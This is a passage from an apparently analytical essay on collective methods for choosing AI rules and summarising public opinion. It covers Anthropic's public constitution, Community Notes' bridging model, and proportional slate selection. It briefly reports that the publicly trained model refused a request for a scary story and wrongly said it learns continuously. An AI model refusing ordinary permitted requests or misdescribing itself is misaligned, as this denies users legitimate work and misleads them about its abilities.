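The finished document had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's own constitution. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* reports a roughly 50% overlap in concepts and values between the two. The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the data, the number of training steps and the random seeds. They also tested Claude Instant 1.2, which Anthropic had already released, to check that the training had worked.

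| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution | Claude Instant 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, language understanding | 72.3% | 72.4% | 73.2% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% | 86.4% |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 | 0 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 | 0 |

The Elo scores come from people who chatted with two models at once and chose the response they preferred, with 500 comparisons for each pair of models. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a 22-point lead wins about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues describe this difference in harmlessness as only just statistically significant, and conclude overall that the models perform equivalently.

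The public model's clearest advantage was on BBQ, a test of social bias that uses questions without enough information to answer them and checks whether the model falls back on stereotypes. The public model was less biased than the standard one in all nine categories, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability. But the test measures stereotypes about disabled people, not whether they can use the service, so a voice-only assistant that many deaf people couldn't use could still get a perfect score.

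In a test of political opinions, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group than the standard model's. The researchers think this is because the public model more often declined to give an opinion.

Some individual answers were stranger. The constitution has a principle favouring the response that is "least scary", and when the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused but the standard model wrote one. Another principle favours responses that indicate learning from mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model answered that it was designed to learn continuously, while the standard model said that its knowledge came from its initial training and did not change.

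People who voted for these principles probably did not have such answers in mind. To object to a rule for good reasons, they needed to know what it would do in practice. Huang and colleagues suggest showing future participants examples of model behaviour. They also had no direct test of how closely either model followed its constitution, so a rule that survived every objection might still have had little effect on the people it was meant to protect.

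### Choosing the groups in advance

The Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders' project did not use clustering, because its organisers already knew which divisions mattered. Konya and colleagues ran four rounds of dialogue. The first was only for Israeli Jews, the second for Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and the third for Palestinian citizens of Israel. The first group had to take part without any sign of goodwill from the others, and the organisers chose the Israeli Jews for this partly because of the imbalance of power. About 120 people from all three groups joined the last round.

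In each round, participants answered open questions on Remesh and voted on one another's answers. The organisers selected the answers that seemed to bridge the divide, and a language model from OpenAI's GPT-4 series turned them into clearer joint statements. Local language experts compared these statements with the original answers, and representatives of all sides reviewed the statements. In the final vote, participants rated every statement on a five-point scale, and the organisers counted "agree" and "strongly agree" as agreement.

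The sides sent different numbers of people, which would have distorted a simple majority vote. Max-min agreement avoids this because each side's percentage counts equally, however many people it sends. At least 90% of participants on every side agreed with each of the five demands to world leaders.

The organisers also asked people to rank the statements. In one score based on these rankings, a statement earned one point for first place, half a point for second, a third for third and so on. Konya and colleagues averaged these points within each side and then across the sides. All sides ranked the demand for a ceasefire and the release of all hostages first. The rankings show people's priorities, which yes-or-no votes don't, but the ranked demands can all be met together, so nobody had to choose between rival rules such as S1 and S4.

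The organisers used two measures to choose which answers went forward. The first was max-min agreement, which can cover many demographic groups, such as those defined by age, gender and religiosity, as well as the opposing sides. Konya and colleagues feared that with so many groups, an answer that bridged the main divide could fail because of low agreement in a single subgroup. Many of the votes at this stage were only predictions, so the low agreement might not be real. They therefore added the statistical model behind Community Notes, which estimates support across the main line of disagreement without using named groups. An answer went forward if it did well on either measure.

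The concern is justified even if every vote is real. Suppose 20 subgroups of 20 voters each are drawn from populations in which 90% agree with a statement. Any given subgroup has about a 13% chance of showing 80% agreement or less, and there is about a 94% chance that at least one of the 20 will. A rule requiring slightly more than 80% agreement in every subgroup would therefore reject the statement nearly every time, even though it is equally popular in all the populations.

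Using few groups hides the deaf voters within the majority, but using many lets accidents and prediction errors block almost any statement. The second measure reduces the effect of accidents, but it also lets through statements that a subgroup has good reason to oppose, because neither measure records why people disagree. The only way to tell an accidental disagreement from a well-founded one is to ask the subgroup why it disagreed.

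The peacebuilders did something like this between two rounds. In the first round, the Israeli Jewish participants had listed justifying the October 7th attack as something they would not accept from the other side. When a small group of Israelis and Palestinians discussed the results, some worried that this would also forbid explaining why the attack happened. They agreed that it was unacceptable to call the attack morally right but acceptable to explain its causes. Discussing the objection let them clarify the rule, whereas a vote against the rule could only have lowered its score.

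The project published a selection of its results, chosen partly because the statements were meant for the outside world. The selection includes the statements that succeeded but gives no full account of those that failed or which side rejected them.

### Starting from an existing rulebook

Two years after the vote on Anthropic's public constitution, OpenAI compared the public's views with its existing Model Spec, which defines how the company wants its models to behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide on how models should behave and found that they largely agreed with the Model Spec. OpenAI changed the document in response to some of the disagreements.

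Secondary accounts give more detail. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports 80% agreement among participants from more than 50 countries of origin, and an update to the guidelines on political content. According to Longterm Wiki, OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals, then adopted some, deferred others, and set the rest aside because of its principles or their infeasibility.

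In the study by Huang and colleagues, disagreement could keep a statement out of the constitution without anyone examining the reasons, whereas at OpenAI it could start a discussion about changing a rule. OpenAI's approach is closer to what contractualism requires, because someone has to consider whether the objection is a good one, and in principle one person's objection could be enough.

However, the company makes that judgement itself. "Not feasible" can be a good answer to an objection if every workable alternative would burden someone more, but it can also mean that the change would be expensive for OpenAI. To tell which, an outsider would need to see the objection, the alternatives and the company's comparison of them. A figure of 80% agreement doesn't show this, and like the percentages for S1, it could hide a small group that is almost unanimously opposed.

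OpenAI has also tried to give people a better idea of what they are judging. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* announced a major revision of the document and described pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour as well as proposed rules. A deaf participant who had to use a voice-only assistant for an afternoon could explain the problem with S1 far better than she could by voting against it. Hearing participants who watched her try might change their votes.

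## How Community Notes finds what both sides rate helpful

Unlike GAC and max-min agreement, Community Notes needs no groups. It estimates each contributor's position on its scale of viewpoints from the ratings alone.

Contributors write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. According to X's help page, the public sees a note if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful. Under its original name, Birdwatch, the system required only that 84% of a note's ratings be helpful. A coordinated group could abuse that rule, and a note could pass with support from only one side.

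### The model term by term

The model from *Birdwatch* is still the core of the system. It predicts the rating that person $u$ gives to note $n$ as a sum:

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

A "helpful" rating counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The terms are:

- $\mu$, the global mean, which reflects how favourable ratings are in general.
- $i_u$, the rater intercept, which reflects how generous this rater is compared with others.
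- $i_n$, the note intercept, which reflects how helpful people find the note beyond what their generosity and viewpoints explain. This is the note's score.
- $f_u f_n$, the rater factor times the note factor. Each factor is a position on the scale of viewpoints, with zero as the neutral middle. The product raises the predicted rating if the rater and the note are on the same side, and lowers it if they are on opposite sides.

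Suppose that the global mean is 0.2, every rater intercept is 0, and there is one rater at +1 and another at −1. The model then makes these predictions for two notes:

| | Note intercept | Note factor | Rater at +1 | Rater at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First note | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.2 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.6 |
| Second note | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 1.0 | 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.2 |

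(Predictions can fall outside the range from 0 to 1 because the model only adds up its terms.)

The rater at +1 prefers the second note. If nine out of ten raters were at +1, the second note would also have the higher predicted average rating, 0.88 against 0.78. But Community Notes scores notes by the intercept, so the first note scores higher, 0.5 against 0.2, however many raters are on each side.

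### Why one-sided support earns a low score

At the start, the system has only the ratings. It then searches for the values of all the terms that make the following total as small as possible:

$$\sum_{u,n}(r_{un}-\hat r_{un})^2+0.15\Big(\mu^2+\sum_u i_u^2+\sum_n i_n^2\Big)+0.03\Big(\sum_u f_u^2+\sum_n f_n^2\Big)$$

The first sum measures how far the predictions are from the actual ratings. The rest is a penalty on values far from zero, which keeps a handful of ratings from producing extreme estimates. The penalty on intercepts is five times as large as the penalty on factors, and this difference is the main reason a note needs helpful ratings from both sides to get a high intercept.

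To see why, suppose that the raters' positions are already fixed and that everyone who rates a new note is at +1. They rate it 0.6 higher than the global mean and their own generosity would predict. For raters at +1, the prediction depends only on the sum $i_n + f_n$, so the ratings alone don't determine how the extra 0.6 is split between the intercept and the factor. The split depends on the penalty, $0.15\,i_n^2+0.03\,f_n^2$, which is smallest for a given sum when $f_n = 5\,i_n$. The factor is therefore about 0.5 and the intercept only about 0.1, and more raters at +1 would hardly change this.

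Now suppose that half of the raters are at −1 and rate the note just as highly. A factor of 0.5 would wrongly predict that they dislike it. The model can fit both sides only with a factor near zero, so almost all of the 0.6 goes into the intercept. The note's score is about six times as high as before, although its average rating is the same.

### From a score to a published note

In 2022, a note needed an intercept of at least 0.40 to become "currently rated helpful", the status that makes it public. A note at −0.08 or below became "currently rated not helpful", and anything in between was labelled "needs more ratings". The first note in the table would have become public and the second would not.

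The system also ignored notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten. After a first round of scoring, it checked each rater's early ratings against the provisional results and dropped anyone who had matched those results less than 66% of the time. Raters who had written notes also needed a good record as authors. These filters removed roughly half of the raters and half of the ratings, and the system then fitted the model again to the remaining data.

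X has since added a good deal to this core. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) describes a pipeline with additional models for particular topics and groups, a minimum surplus of helpful ratings, and filters based on the tags that raters attach. X also limits partisanship directly by requiring a note's factor to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The second note in the table, with a factor of 0.6, would fail this test even if its intercept were high enough. All of these models still place people on one scale.

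### Effects, coverage and delay

Twitter's researchers tested the notes on users who were not contributors. Some saw only a potentially misleading post, some saw the post with a note, and others rated how helpful the note was. In a December 2021 survey of 7,387 people, those who saw a note chosen by the model were 41% less likely to agree with the post than those who saw no note. For notes chosen by the old 84% rule, the reduction was 22%. The researchers used this survey to choose between algorithms, so the 41% figure may be partly due to luck. In a new survey of 15,935 people in April 2022, the reduction was about 26%.

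Nearly 80% of Democrats found the selected notes at least somewhat helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans. If the two parties were the groups, max-min agreement would be below 50%, far lower than for any of the peacebuilders' statements. Still, in the December survey, the model's notes scored about ten percentage points higher with Republicans than those of the simpler baseline algorithms, and about three points higher with Democrats.

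In an experiment on the live platform, *Birdwatch* found that users who saw a note on a post were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the post. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a 2026 study by Chuai and colleagues that also found that published notes reduce resharing.

Most notes never get that far. Andreou and Sirivianos analysed X's public data up to June 2026, which contained 2.33 million notes with enough ratings to score, and X had published 10.85% of them. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) gives a similar figure of about 10%. The rate varies widely by topic:

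| Topic | Share of notes published |
|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% |
| COVID and vaccines | 9.0% |
| Elections | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% |

These rates are approximate, because the researchers sorted notes with mostly English keywords and could assign only 21% of them to a topic. But the pattern is what one would expect from a bridging system. People have no political reason to defend a cryptocurrency scam, while people on opposite sides of a war often disagree about what counts as misleading. The Birdwatch researchers warned of this in 2022, and feared that in an extreme case the system would be good only at judging notes on trivial topics.

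*The trust consensus paradox*, by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, reports that accurate, well-sourced notes on politically charged events frequently went unpublished. When a helpful note did appear, the median delay after the post was more than 15 hours, and posts get most of their views in the first few hours. ISD also found notes on only 10% of its sample of popular false posts about Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024. The effect on people who see a note is therefore much larger than the effect on everyone who sees the post. In November 2025, X responded to criticism of the delays by announcing a pilot of a new way of combining scores to speed up notes, according to a 2025 public comment to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions.

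A note can also fail because too few people rate it. Notes in Greek received a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and X published only 7.76% of the Greek notes. Andreou and Sirivianos estimate that the rate would have been 11.68% if Greek notes had received as many ratings as notes elsewhere. So a low publication rate in a small community may not be a result of disagreement.

### Manipulated ratings

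People sometimes organise to change a note's status. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as not helpful. The note had reached "helpful" status about three hours after someone proposed it, and lost that status after about a day. The Tow Center, which investigated the case, found at least twenty more such appeals from that channel and one other.

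Coordinated raters can also help lower-quality notes pass the threshold. *Gaming Consensus* (2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested the core model on historical data from X, without the protections that X has built around it. Up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes could have passed with fewer than ten strategic ratings. The researchers also developed a further defence, population sample filtering, which X now uses.

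Even with good defences, a high score is only indirect evidence that opposed people agreed, because Community Notes has to infer people's sides from how they rate.

### Giving some raters more weight

Contributors have a reason to rate notes the way they expect others to. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) explains that a contributor's "rating impact" rises when a rating matches the note's eventual status and falls when it doesn't. New contributors must reach a score of 5 before they can write notes. According to an older version of Community Notes' *Contributor scores*, the system also filters out people whose helpfulness scores are too low.

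Among the raters who remain, the core model gives everyone equal influence on a note's score once it has allowed for their generosity and viewpoint. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, propose to change this by giving each rater a quality sensitivity, $\rho_u$:

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+\rho_u i_n+f_u f_n$$

The new term measures how strongly a person's ratings follow the estimated quality of notes after the model has removed the effect of viewpoint. If $\rho_u$ is 1 for everyone, this is the old model. Suppose that, after these adjustments, one rater puts a note at 0.6 and another puts it at 0. With equal weights and no penalty, the note's score is 0.3. If the first rater has a sensitivity of 1.5 and the second 0.5, the score becomes

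$$\frac{1.5\times0.6+0.5\times0}{1.5^2+0.5^2}=0.36$$

Goyal and colleagues considered a simpler method, which gives more weight to raters whose behaviour is easy to predict. It favoured the strongest partisans, because they are the easiest to predict.

They tested their method on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. On notes with many ratings, it needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the old model's accuracy, which could shorten the delays. Simulated attacks also moved the scores much less. But there is no independent record of which real notes are good, so these tests rely on internal consistency, such as how quickly a score settles as ratings come in.

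That is a serious limitation if the aim is to find well-founded objections. Suppose a deaf rater marks down every note whose only source is a video without captions. She has a good reason, but her ratings will match the general estimate less closely than other people's, so her weight will fall. According to Andreou and Sirivianos, Alimohammadi and colleagues (2026) argue that moderation by consensus pressures minority raters to follow the majority, and propose weighting raters by demonstrated reliability instead of agreement. This would help the deaf rater only if the platform measured reliability against something other than majority opinion.

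### A single line of division

Twitter's researchers used a single scale in 2022 because adding a second reduced the prediction error only from 0.076 to 0.073 and made the results harder to interpret. They expected to add more scales as the number of contributors grew, but four years later the system still has one.

That scale is mostly political. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, examined the ideological scale that the system infers. Andreou and Sirivianos report that this study covered 13 countries, and that X's scale corresponded to left and right and partly to hostility towards elites. The study's main criticism, given in its title, is that a system that waits for agreement across this divide does too little about the most polarising content.

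Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one scale is enough. They fitted the model with different numbers of dimensions, held back 2% of the ratings, and checked how well each version predicted them. The error was 0.309 with one dimension, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three, so the second dimension helped and the third added very little. They interpret the second dimension as trust in institutions such as public health agencies and mainstream news outlets, which can differ even between people who vote for the same party.

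The second dimension reflects something stable about the raters, not just which topics are controversial. The researchers estimated people's positions without any notes on COVID or Ukraine, then predicted how the same people rated notes on those two topics. The second dimension improved the predictions for both topics, and by more than the first did. The test couldn't confirm that the second dimension measures trust in institutions.

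Notes that divide people along the second dimension are much less likely to be published. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided people politically, X published 71.5% of those closest to neutral on the second dimension and 11.7% of those furthest from it. The notes furthest from neutral also had low intercepts in the two-dimensional fit, so the single scale does not explain the whole gap, and adding a dimension would not get these notes published under the current rule. Some of them may be less helpful. However, the single scale does not show that people at one end of the second dimension support them.

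Better statistics can show how many divides there are, but someone would still have to decide which of them a note should bridge. With two divides, X could require agreement across both, which would be stricter than the present rule, or across either one, which would be more permissive.

### What the score certifies

The Community Notes model can also score the constructed vote. Put group A at +1 and group B at −1, count agreement as 1 and disagreement as 0, and assume a global mean of 0.5 and rater intercepts of 0. The four statements then have these scores:

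| Statement | Note intercept | Note factor |
|---|---|---|
| S1: "answer by voice only" | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| S2: "give equal help to users of every religion" | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| S3: "be fair" | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| S4: "answer in text, with voice on request" | 0.38 | 0.02 |

At the 2022 cut-off of 0.40, S1 passes, S4 just misses and S2 clearly fails. A different mean would move all the intercepts up or down together, and so change which statements pass, but S1 would still rank first and S2 last.

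The model predicts that each deaf voter will rate S1 at about 0.96, like everyone else, but each of them gives it 0. Neither their generosity nor their position on the scale explains the difference, so the model treats it as random error. A second dimension would not help, because four people are too few to create one.

Raters on X also judge whether a note gives useful context for a post, which is a much easier question than Scanlon's. A Republican can find a correction of a Republican politician helpful without giving anything up, whereas a resident who accepts S1 has to live with a voice-only service. The rating form lets people choose reasons from a list, which is more than a Polis vote records. But those reasons explain why the note is or isn't helpful, and a rater who would bear a heavy burden can't show how heavy it is.

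The people who rate notes are not necessarily the people affected by them, either. Contributors volunteer, and Andreou and Sirivianos found that a small minority of them cast most of the ratings. Someone wrongly accused of lying in a note has an obvious objection to it, but the system doesn't request that person's view or give it any special weight.

### When nothing passes

If no note on a post reaches the threshold, X shows none. The designers of Birdwatch thought it worse to publish a bad note than to miss a good one. But showing no note can also do harm. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a finding by Pennycook and colleagues (2020) that when some false headlines carry a warning, people think the false headlines without one are more accurate than they would if no headlines carried warnings.

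A public body that has to set up an AI assistant can't show nothing, because the assistant must answer residents in some form from its first day. If the body raised the cut-off to 0.50 as a precaution, S1 and S4 would both fail, and the assistant would answer in whatever way its developer had built it to. If that were by voice only, deaf residents would be as excluded as under S1, although nobody had voted for the arrangement. In a contractualist comparison, the default is one of the alternatives, and people can object to it like any other. A stricter threshold protects people only if they could accept what happens when every proposal fails.

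## Slates that leave no large group out

A public body that only wants to learn what residents think can publish a slate, a short list of statements that together represent the population, instead of looking for one statement that wins over both sides. Fish and colleagues designed a process for writing such a slate and proved that it never leaves out a large group of people who agree with one another, provided that a language model answers certain questions perfectly.

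### Two kinds of query

Fish and colleagues use the 2016 Brexit referendum to show how a fixed list can leave out options, since voters could choose only between the status quo and a clean break. A language model can write the options in between, but nobody can prove much about how it will behave.

Fish and colleagues therefore split the work in two. They first assume that the model answers certain queries perfectly, and prove what a process built on those queries guarantees. Then they measure how close an actual model comes to that. When better models appear, the proof still holds and researchers only have to repeat the measurements.

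A discriminative query is a question about how a given person would rate a given statement. The rating measures how well the statement captures the person's whole view of the topic. A perfect answer for person $i$ and statement $\alpha$ is the person's actual rating, $u_i(\alpha)$.

A generative query is a request for a new statement. It specifies a set of people $S$ and a number $r$, and the perfect answer is the statement whose $r$-th highest rating in $S$ is as high as possible:

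$$\text{Gen}(S,r)=\arg\max_{\alpha}\ \max\nolimits_{(r)}\{u_i(\alpha): i\in S\}$$

Here $\max_{(r)}$ means the $r$-th highest value. Suppose that $S$ contains five people and that only three statements are possible:

| Statement | Ratings from the five people | Highest | Third-highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 5, 5, 5, 1, 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Z | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

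With $r = 1$ the answer is X, which suits one person perfectly and nobody else. With $r = 3$ it is Y, which pleases a majority. With $r = 5$ it is Z, because the fifth-highest of five ratings is the lowest.

### When a coalition has a complaint

With 100 people and a slate of five, each statement stands for 20 people. Balanced justified representation (BJR) requires that there be a way to match every person to one statement on the slate, 20 people to each, so that no coalition has a valid complaint. For $n$ people and $k$ statements, a coalition $S$ has a valid complaint if some alternative statement $\alpha$ and some threshold $\vartheta$ meet three conditions:

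- The coalition is large enough to deserve a statement: $|S|\ge n/k$.
- Its members agree on the alternative: $u_i(\alpha)\ge\vartheta$ for everyone in $S$.
- The slate serves all of them worse: $u_i(\omega(i))<\vartheta$ for everyone in $S$, where $\omega(i)$ is the statement matched to person $i$.

The alternative can be any statement, even one nobody has written yet. But BJR can still leave up to 19 people without a statement they would all prefer, because a coalition needs at least 20.

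The equal matching keeps the slate proportional. Suppose two of three people share one view, the third holds another, and the slate holds three statements. An older guarantee, justified representation (JR), requires only that every large enough like-minded group include someone who approves of a statement on the slate. A slate with one statement for the majority and two for the third person would satisfy JR. BJR rules it out because the majority's only statement can be matched to just one of its two members, which leaves the other with a complaint.

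The threshold has to be the same for everyone in the coalition. It might seem fairer to let people complain whenever each of them would be better off with the alternative, but some populations would then have a complaint against every possible slate. Fish and colleagues prove this with ratings like these:

| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Cleo | 0 | 1 | 2 |

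Suppose another three people rate three other statements in the same pattern, and the slate has three places. Two people are then enough for a complaint, and one of the trios gets at most one statement. If Ana's trio gets only α, Ben and Cleo would both prefer β, which Ben rates 2 rather than 1 and Cleo rates 1 rather than 0. Giving the trio only β or γ creates the same problem for a different pair. Under BJR's common threshold, Ben and Cleo have no complaint, because Ben's rating of α already meets a threshold of 1, and Cleo's rating of β falls short of a threshold of 2.

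*Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses a common threshold in a guarantee that lets larger groups claim several places. For example, two fifths of the population can claim two places out of five. This group can complain if all its members value an unselected response at or above some level, but fewer than two selected responses reach that level for anyone in the group.

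### Building the slate

The process adds one statement to the slate at a time. To choose five statements for 100 people, it first uses a generative query to find the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible. It then uses discriminative queries to find the 20 people who would rate that statement highest, assigns them to it and sets them aside. It repeats these steps with the remaining 80 people, then with 60, 40 and 20.

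No coalition can have a complaint at the end. Suppose that 20 people all rate some alternative at 5 or higher. At the start of the first round in which the process sets any of them aside, all 20 are still there, so the alternative is a possible answer with a 20th-highest rating of at least 5. The process chooses the possible answer whose 20th-highest rating is greatest, so the statement it picks also has a 20th-highest rating of at least 5. The 20 people it matches to that statement therefore all rate it at 5 or higher. At least one of them belongs to the coalition, so the complaint fails.

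A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so each query about a large population has to rely on a sample. Fish and colleagues prove that with 100 people and five places, no process can guarantee BJR if each generative query covers at most 16 people, however many queries it makes. Their proof uses an artificial population in which every small set of people has a statement that only they like. If opinions have more structure than that, a random sample works with high probability, and the sample size needed doesn't depend on the size of the population.

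The sample size that the theorem requires grows with at least the fourth power of the number of statements in the slate, so going from five statements to 25 multiplies it by at least 625. Protecting smaller groups with a longer slate therefore takes a much larger sample, at least if the organisers want the proof to apply.

### The abortion-policy pilot

Fish and colleagues tried out the process in August 2024. They recruited 100 US residents who matched the population by gender and 2020 presidential vote. The participants answered open questions about abortion, summed up their position in three sentences, and rated five example statements on a scale from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally").

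To test the discriminative queries, the researchers hid one of a person's five ratings and had OpenAI's GPT-4o predict it from the person's other answers. The predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. When two true ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. Both figures are averages over the whole sample, so they don't measure how well the model predicts a small minority's ratings.

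Generative queries were harder because GPT-4o was poor at working out which people could agree on a statement. The researchers therefore used clustering to form like-minded groups and asked the model only to write statements for each group. They instructed it to judge its success by the least satisfied person, then kept the candidate statement with the best predicted ratings.

They also tested the writing step on random groups of four participants. In 79% of the groups, the best of four generated statements had a higher minimum rating than any statement the participants had written. These ratings were also predictions, because the participants never saw the generated texts. As *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) points out, the method assumes that the model's answer maximises the objective in the prompt. The 79% result is encouraging, but it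 doesn't show that no better statement exists.

Three of the five statements on the final slate supported broadly legal abortion. One supported making it illegal in most cases. The last opposed abortion as birth control but would permit it in cases of rape, incest, or danger to the mother's life.

A fresh sample of 100 people then rated these statements together with five others, which GPT-4o had written in a single step from the same survey answers. For each slate, the researchers matched 20 people to each statement in the way that gave the highest average rating:

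| | Slate from the process | Slate from a single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Statement captures my view "exceptionally" | 54 | 50 |
| "Excellently" | 30 | 28 |
| Less than "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Mean rating (0 to 6) | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| Largest coalition that preferred a statement from the other slate | 5 | 9 |

Of the 100 people, 84 felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented. That is a good result on such a divisive subject, but the single prompt reached 78 without any guarantee. Most of the success may therefore come from GPT-4o's ability to write typical opinions about a famous controversy. The process has a clearer advantage in the last row of the table, which counts coalitions by BJR's common threshold. Neither slate left a coalition close to the 20 people needed for a valid complaint, although a statement outside both slates might have united more people.

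The guarantee does not cover small groups, as the first survey shows. About eight of the 100 participants favoured an example statement that would allow abortion in the first trimester and restrict it afterwards, but nothing on the process's slate expresses their view. Fish and colleagues note that eight people are too few for a complaint. The slate from the single prompt includes such a statement. The process instead gave three places to nearly identical statements, as proportionality requires when about 60 people out of 100 share a view.

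### When the answers are only roughly right

The model's predicted ratings are often wrong by a point, which weakens the guarantee. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) calculates by how much. Suppose that the predictions are wrong by at most $\beta$ points, and that each generative query finds a statement with at least a share $\gamma$ of the greatest possible support. The paper's process then rules out complaints only from coalitions that are $1/\gamma$ times the usual size and whose members all rate the statements assigned to them more than $2\beta$ points below the threshold.

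If $\beta$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.8, a coalition needs 25 people instead of 20, and the slate has to fall short by more than two points for each of them. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no other algorithm could lower the two-point threshold, and that none could lower the required coalition size by much. But $\beta$ is the largest error the model ever makes, and the pilot's figure of 0.93 is an average, so that figure doesn't establish how strong the guarantee would be in the pilot.

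The new process also replaces the fixed number of statements with a limit on the total number of words. Each person controls an equal share of the words, and a group can claim any statement that is no longer than its members' combined shares. With $n$ people and a limit of $B$ words, a statement of $c$ words needs about $cn/B$ supporters.

Boehmer and colleagues tested this on three sets of patients' drug reviews and on 41 residents' suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. On a scale from 1 to 6, people's average rating of the statement matched to them was 3.4 to 3.9, compared with 2.8 to 3.1 when GPT-4o wrote the slate from the same texts in one step. They also checked 100 alternative statements for each set of texts. Between 5% and 19% of these gave some coalition a valid complaint against the new slates, compared with 13% to 65% for the one-step slates.

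GPT-4o, not the patients or residents, supplied all the ratings, both when the process built the slates and when the researchers evaluated them. The researchers used a different prompt for the evaluation and report that the two prompts' ratings correlated only weakly, which they treat as a sign that the evaluation was independent. But both prompts were supposed to predict how the same people would rate the same statements, so if their ratings differ that much, at least one prompt must often be wrong.

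The original paper suggests a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model. Participants would vote on one another's statements as well as on the finished slate, and the organisers would adopt the slate only if none of the participants' statements gave a coalition a valid complaint.

### Bridging and proportional selection compared

Hafid and colleagues compared bridging with proportional methods on votes that Americans had cast on Remesh about the right to protest. The algorithms selected only from opinions that participants had written. The bridging algorithm picked the opinions with the highest minimum agreement across five political groups, from very liberal to very conservative. The researchers counted a person as unrepresented if she approved of none of the selected opinions.

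Two of the six questions, with 105 and 307 participants, were controversial, meaning that five randomly chosen opinions left more than 20% of people unrepresented. On these questions, the methods based on JR and BJR generally left fewer people unrepresented than bridging did. A variant of BJR that also avoids near-duplicates did best when the algorithms could select only two or three opinions. Bridging beat a simple popularity ranking and, as its design would suggest, was the best method for finding a single opinion acceptable to every political group.

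One reason for caution is that Remesh had predicted the missing votes, and the researchers converted each prediction into a yes or a no. They repeated the comparison with complete votes from 174 groups of five people in the UK, and the proportional methods again did well. But those data didn't include political leanings, so the researchers could test bridging only on the American data.

Revel, Milli and colleagues raise a related objection to bridging in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025). In their example, a bridging algorithm gives too much space to posts about one player, Kadeem Allen, and too little to the legitimate interests of the broader fan bases. They propose ranking comments by whatever score a platform prefers, such as civility, as long as the selected set satisfies justified representation (JR). This requirement restricts the platform only slightly,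 since according to Hafid and colleagues, one or two comments out of eight were typically enough to satisfy JR in that study.

That also shows that JR is a weak requirement. In the constructed vote, a slate containing S1 and S3 ("be fair") counts as representing a deaf voter who agrees with S3, even though S1 would shut her out of the service.

### Four voters and a slate of five

The four deaf voters have no complaint under BJR because, with 100 voters and five statements, they would need 16 more people who agreed with them and were just as badly served. On their own, they could complain only if the slate had at least 25 statements, since 100/25 = 4. Even then, BJR would be satisfied if one of the four had a statement she rated highly enough, because the other three would be too few.

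A word limit helps the deaf voters more. S4, "answer in text, with voice on request", has seven words. If the limit is 175 words, enough for five 35-word statements, S4 needs 7 × 100/175 = 4 supporters, so the deaf voters could claim a place for it. If they wanted 35 words to explain why a voice-only service excludes them, they would need 20 supporters again.

In Scanlon's theory, one person's objection can be enough to reject a principle, and people cannot combine their objections into a stronger one. Under BJR, 20 people who mildly prefer another statement can object, but four people who would lose a public service cannot. The threshold ensures that the members of a coalition agree, but it doesn't measure how much is at stake for them.

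BJR also ignores how the alternative would affect everyone else. Thirty members of group B did not agree with S2, the rule of equal help for users of every religion. Suppose that 20 of them gave top marks to "help people of our religion first" and lower marks to everything on the slate. Under BJR, they would have a valid complaint, and the organisers would have to include that view or a similar one. Yet users of other religions could reasonably reject that view as a rule for the assistant. This is a defect if the public body treats the slate as a list of acceptable rules, but not if the slate is a report on public opinion, which should show that the view exists.

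A slate can also contain statements that contradict one another. No law could follow all five statements on abortion. The 20 people matched to the statement against legal abortion were very critical of the three that supported it. The 84 people who felt well represented each had a statement close to their own view, but they had not agreed on a policy. Similarly, a public body given a slate with both S1 and S4 would learn that residents hold both opinions, but it would still have to decide how the assistant should answer.

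### Maximising the lowest rating

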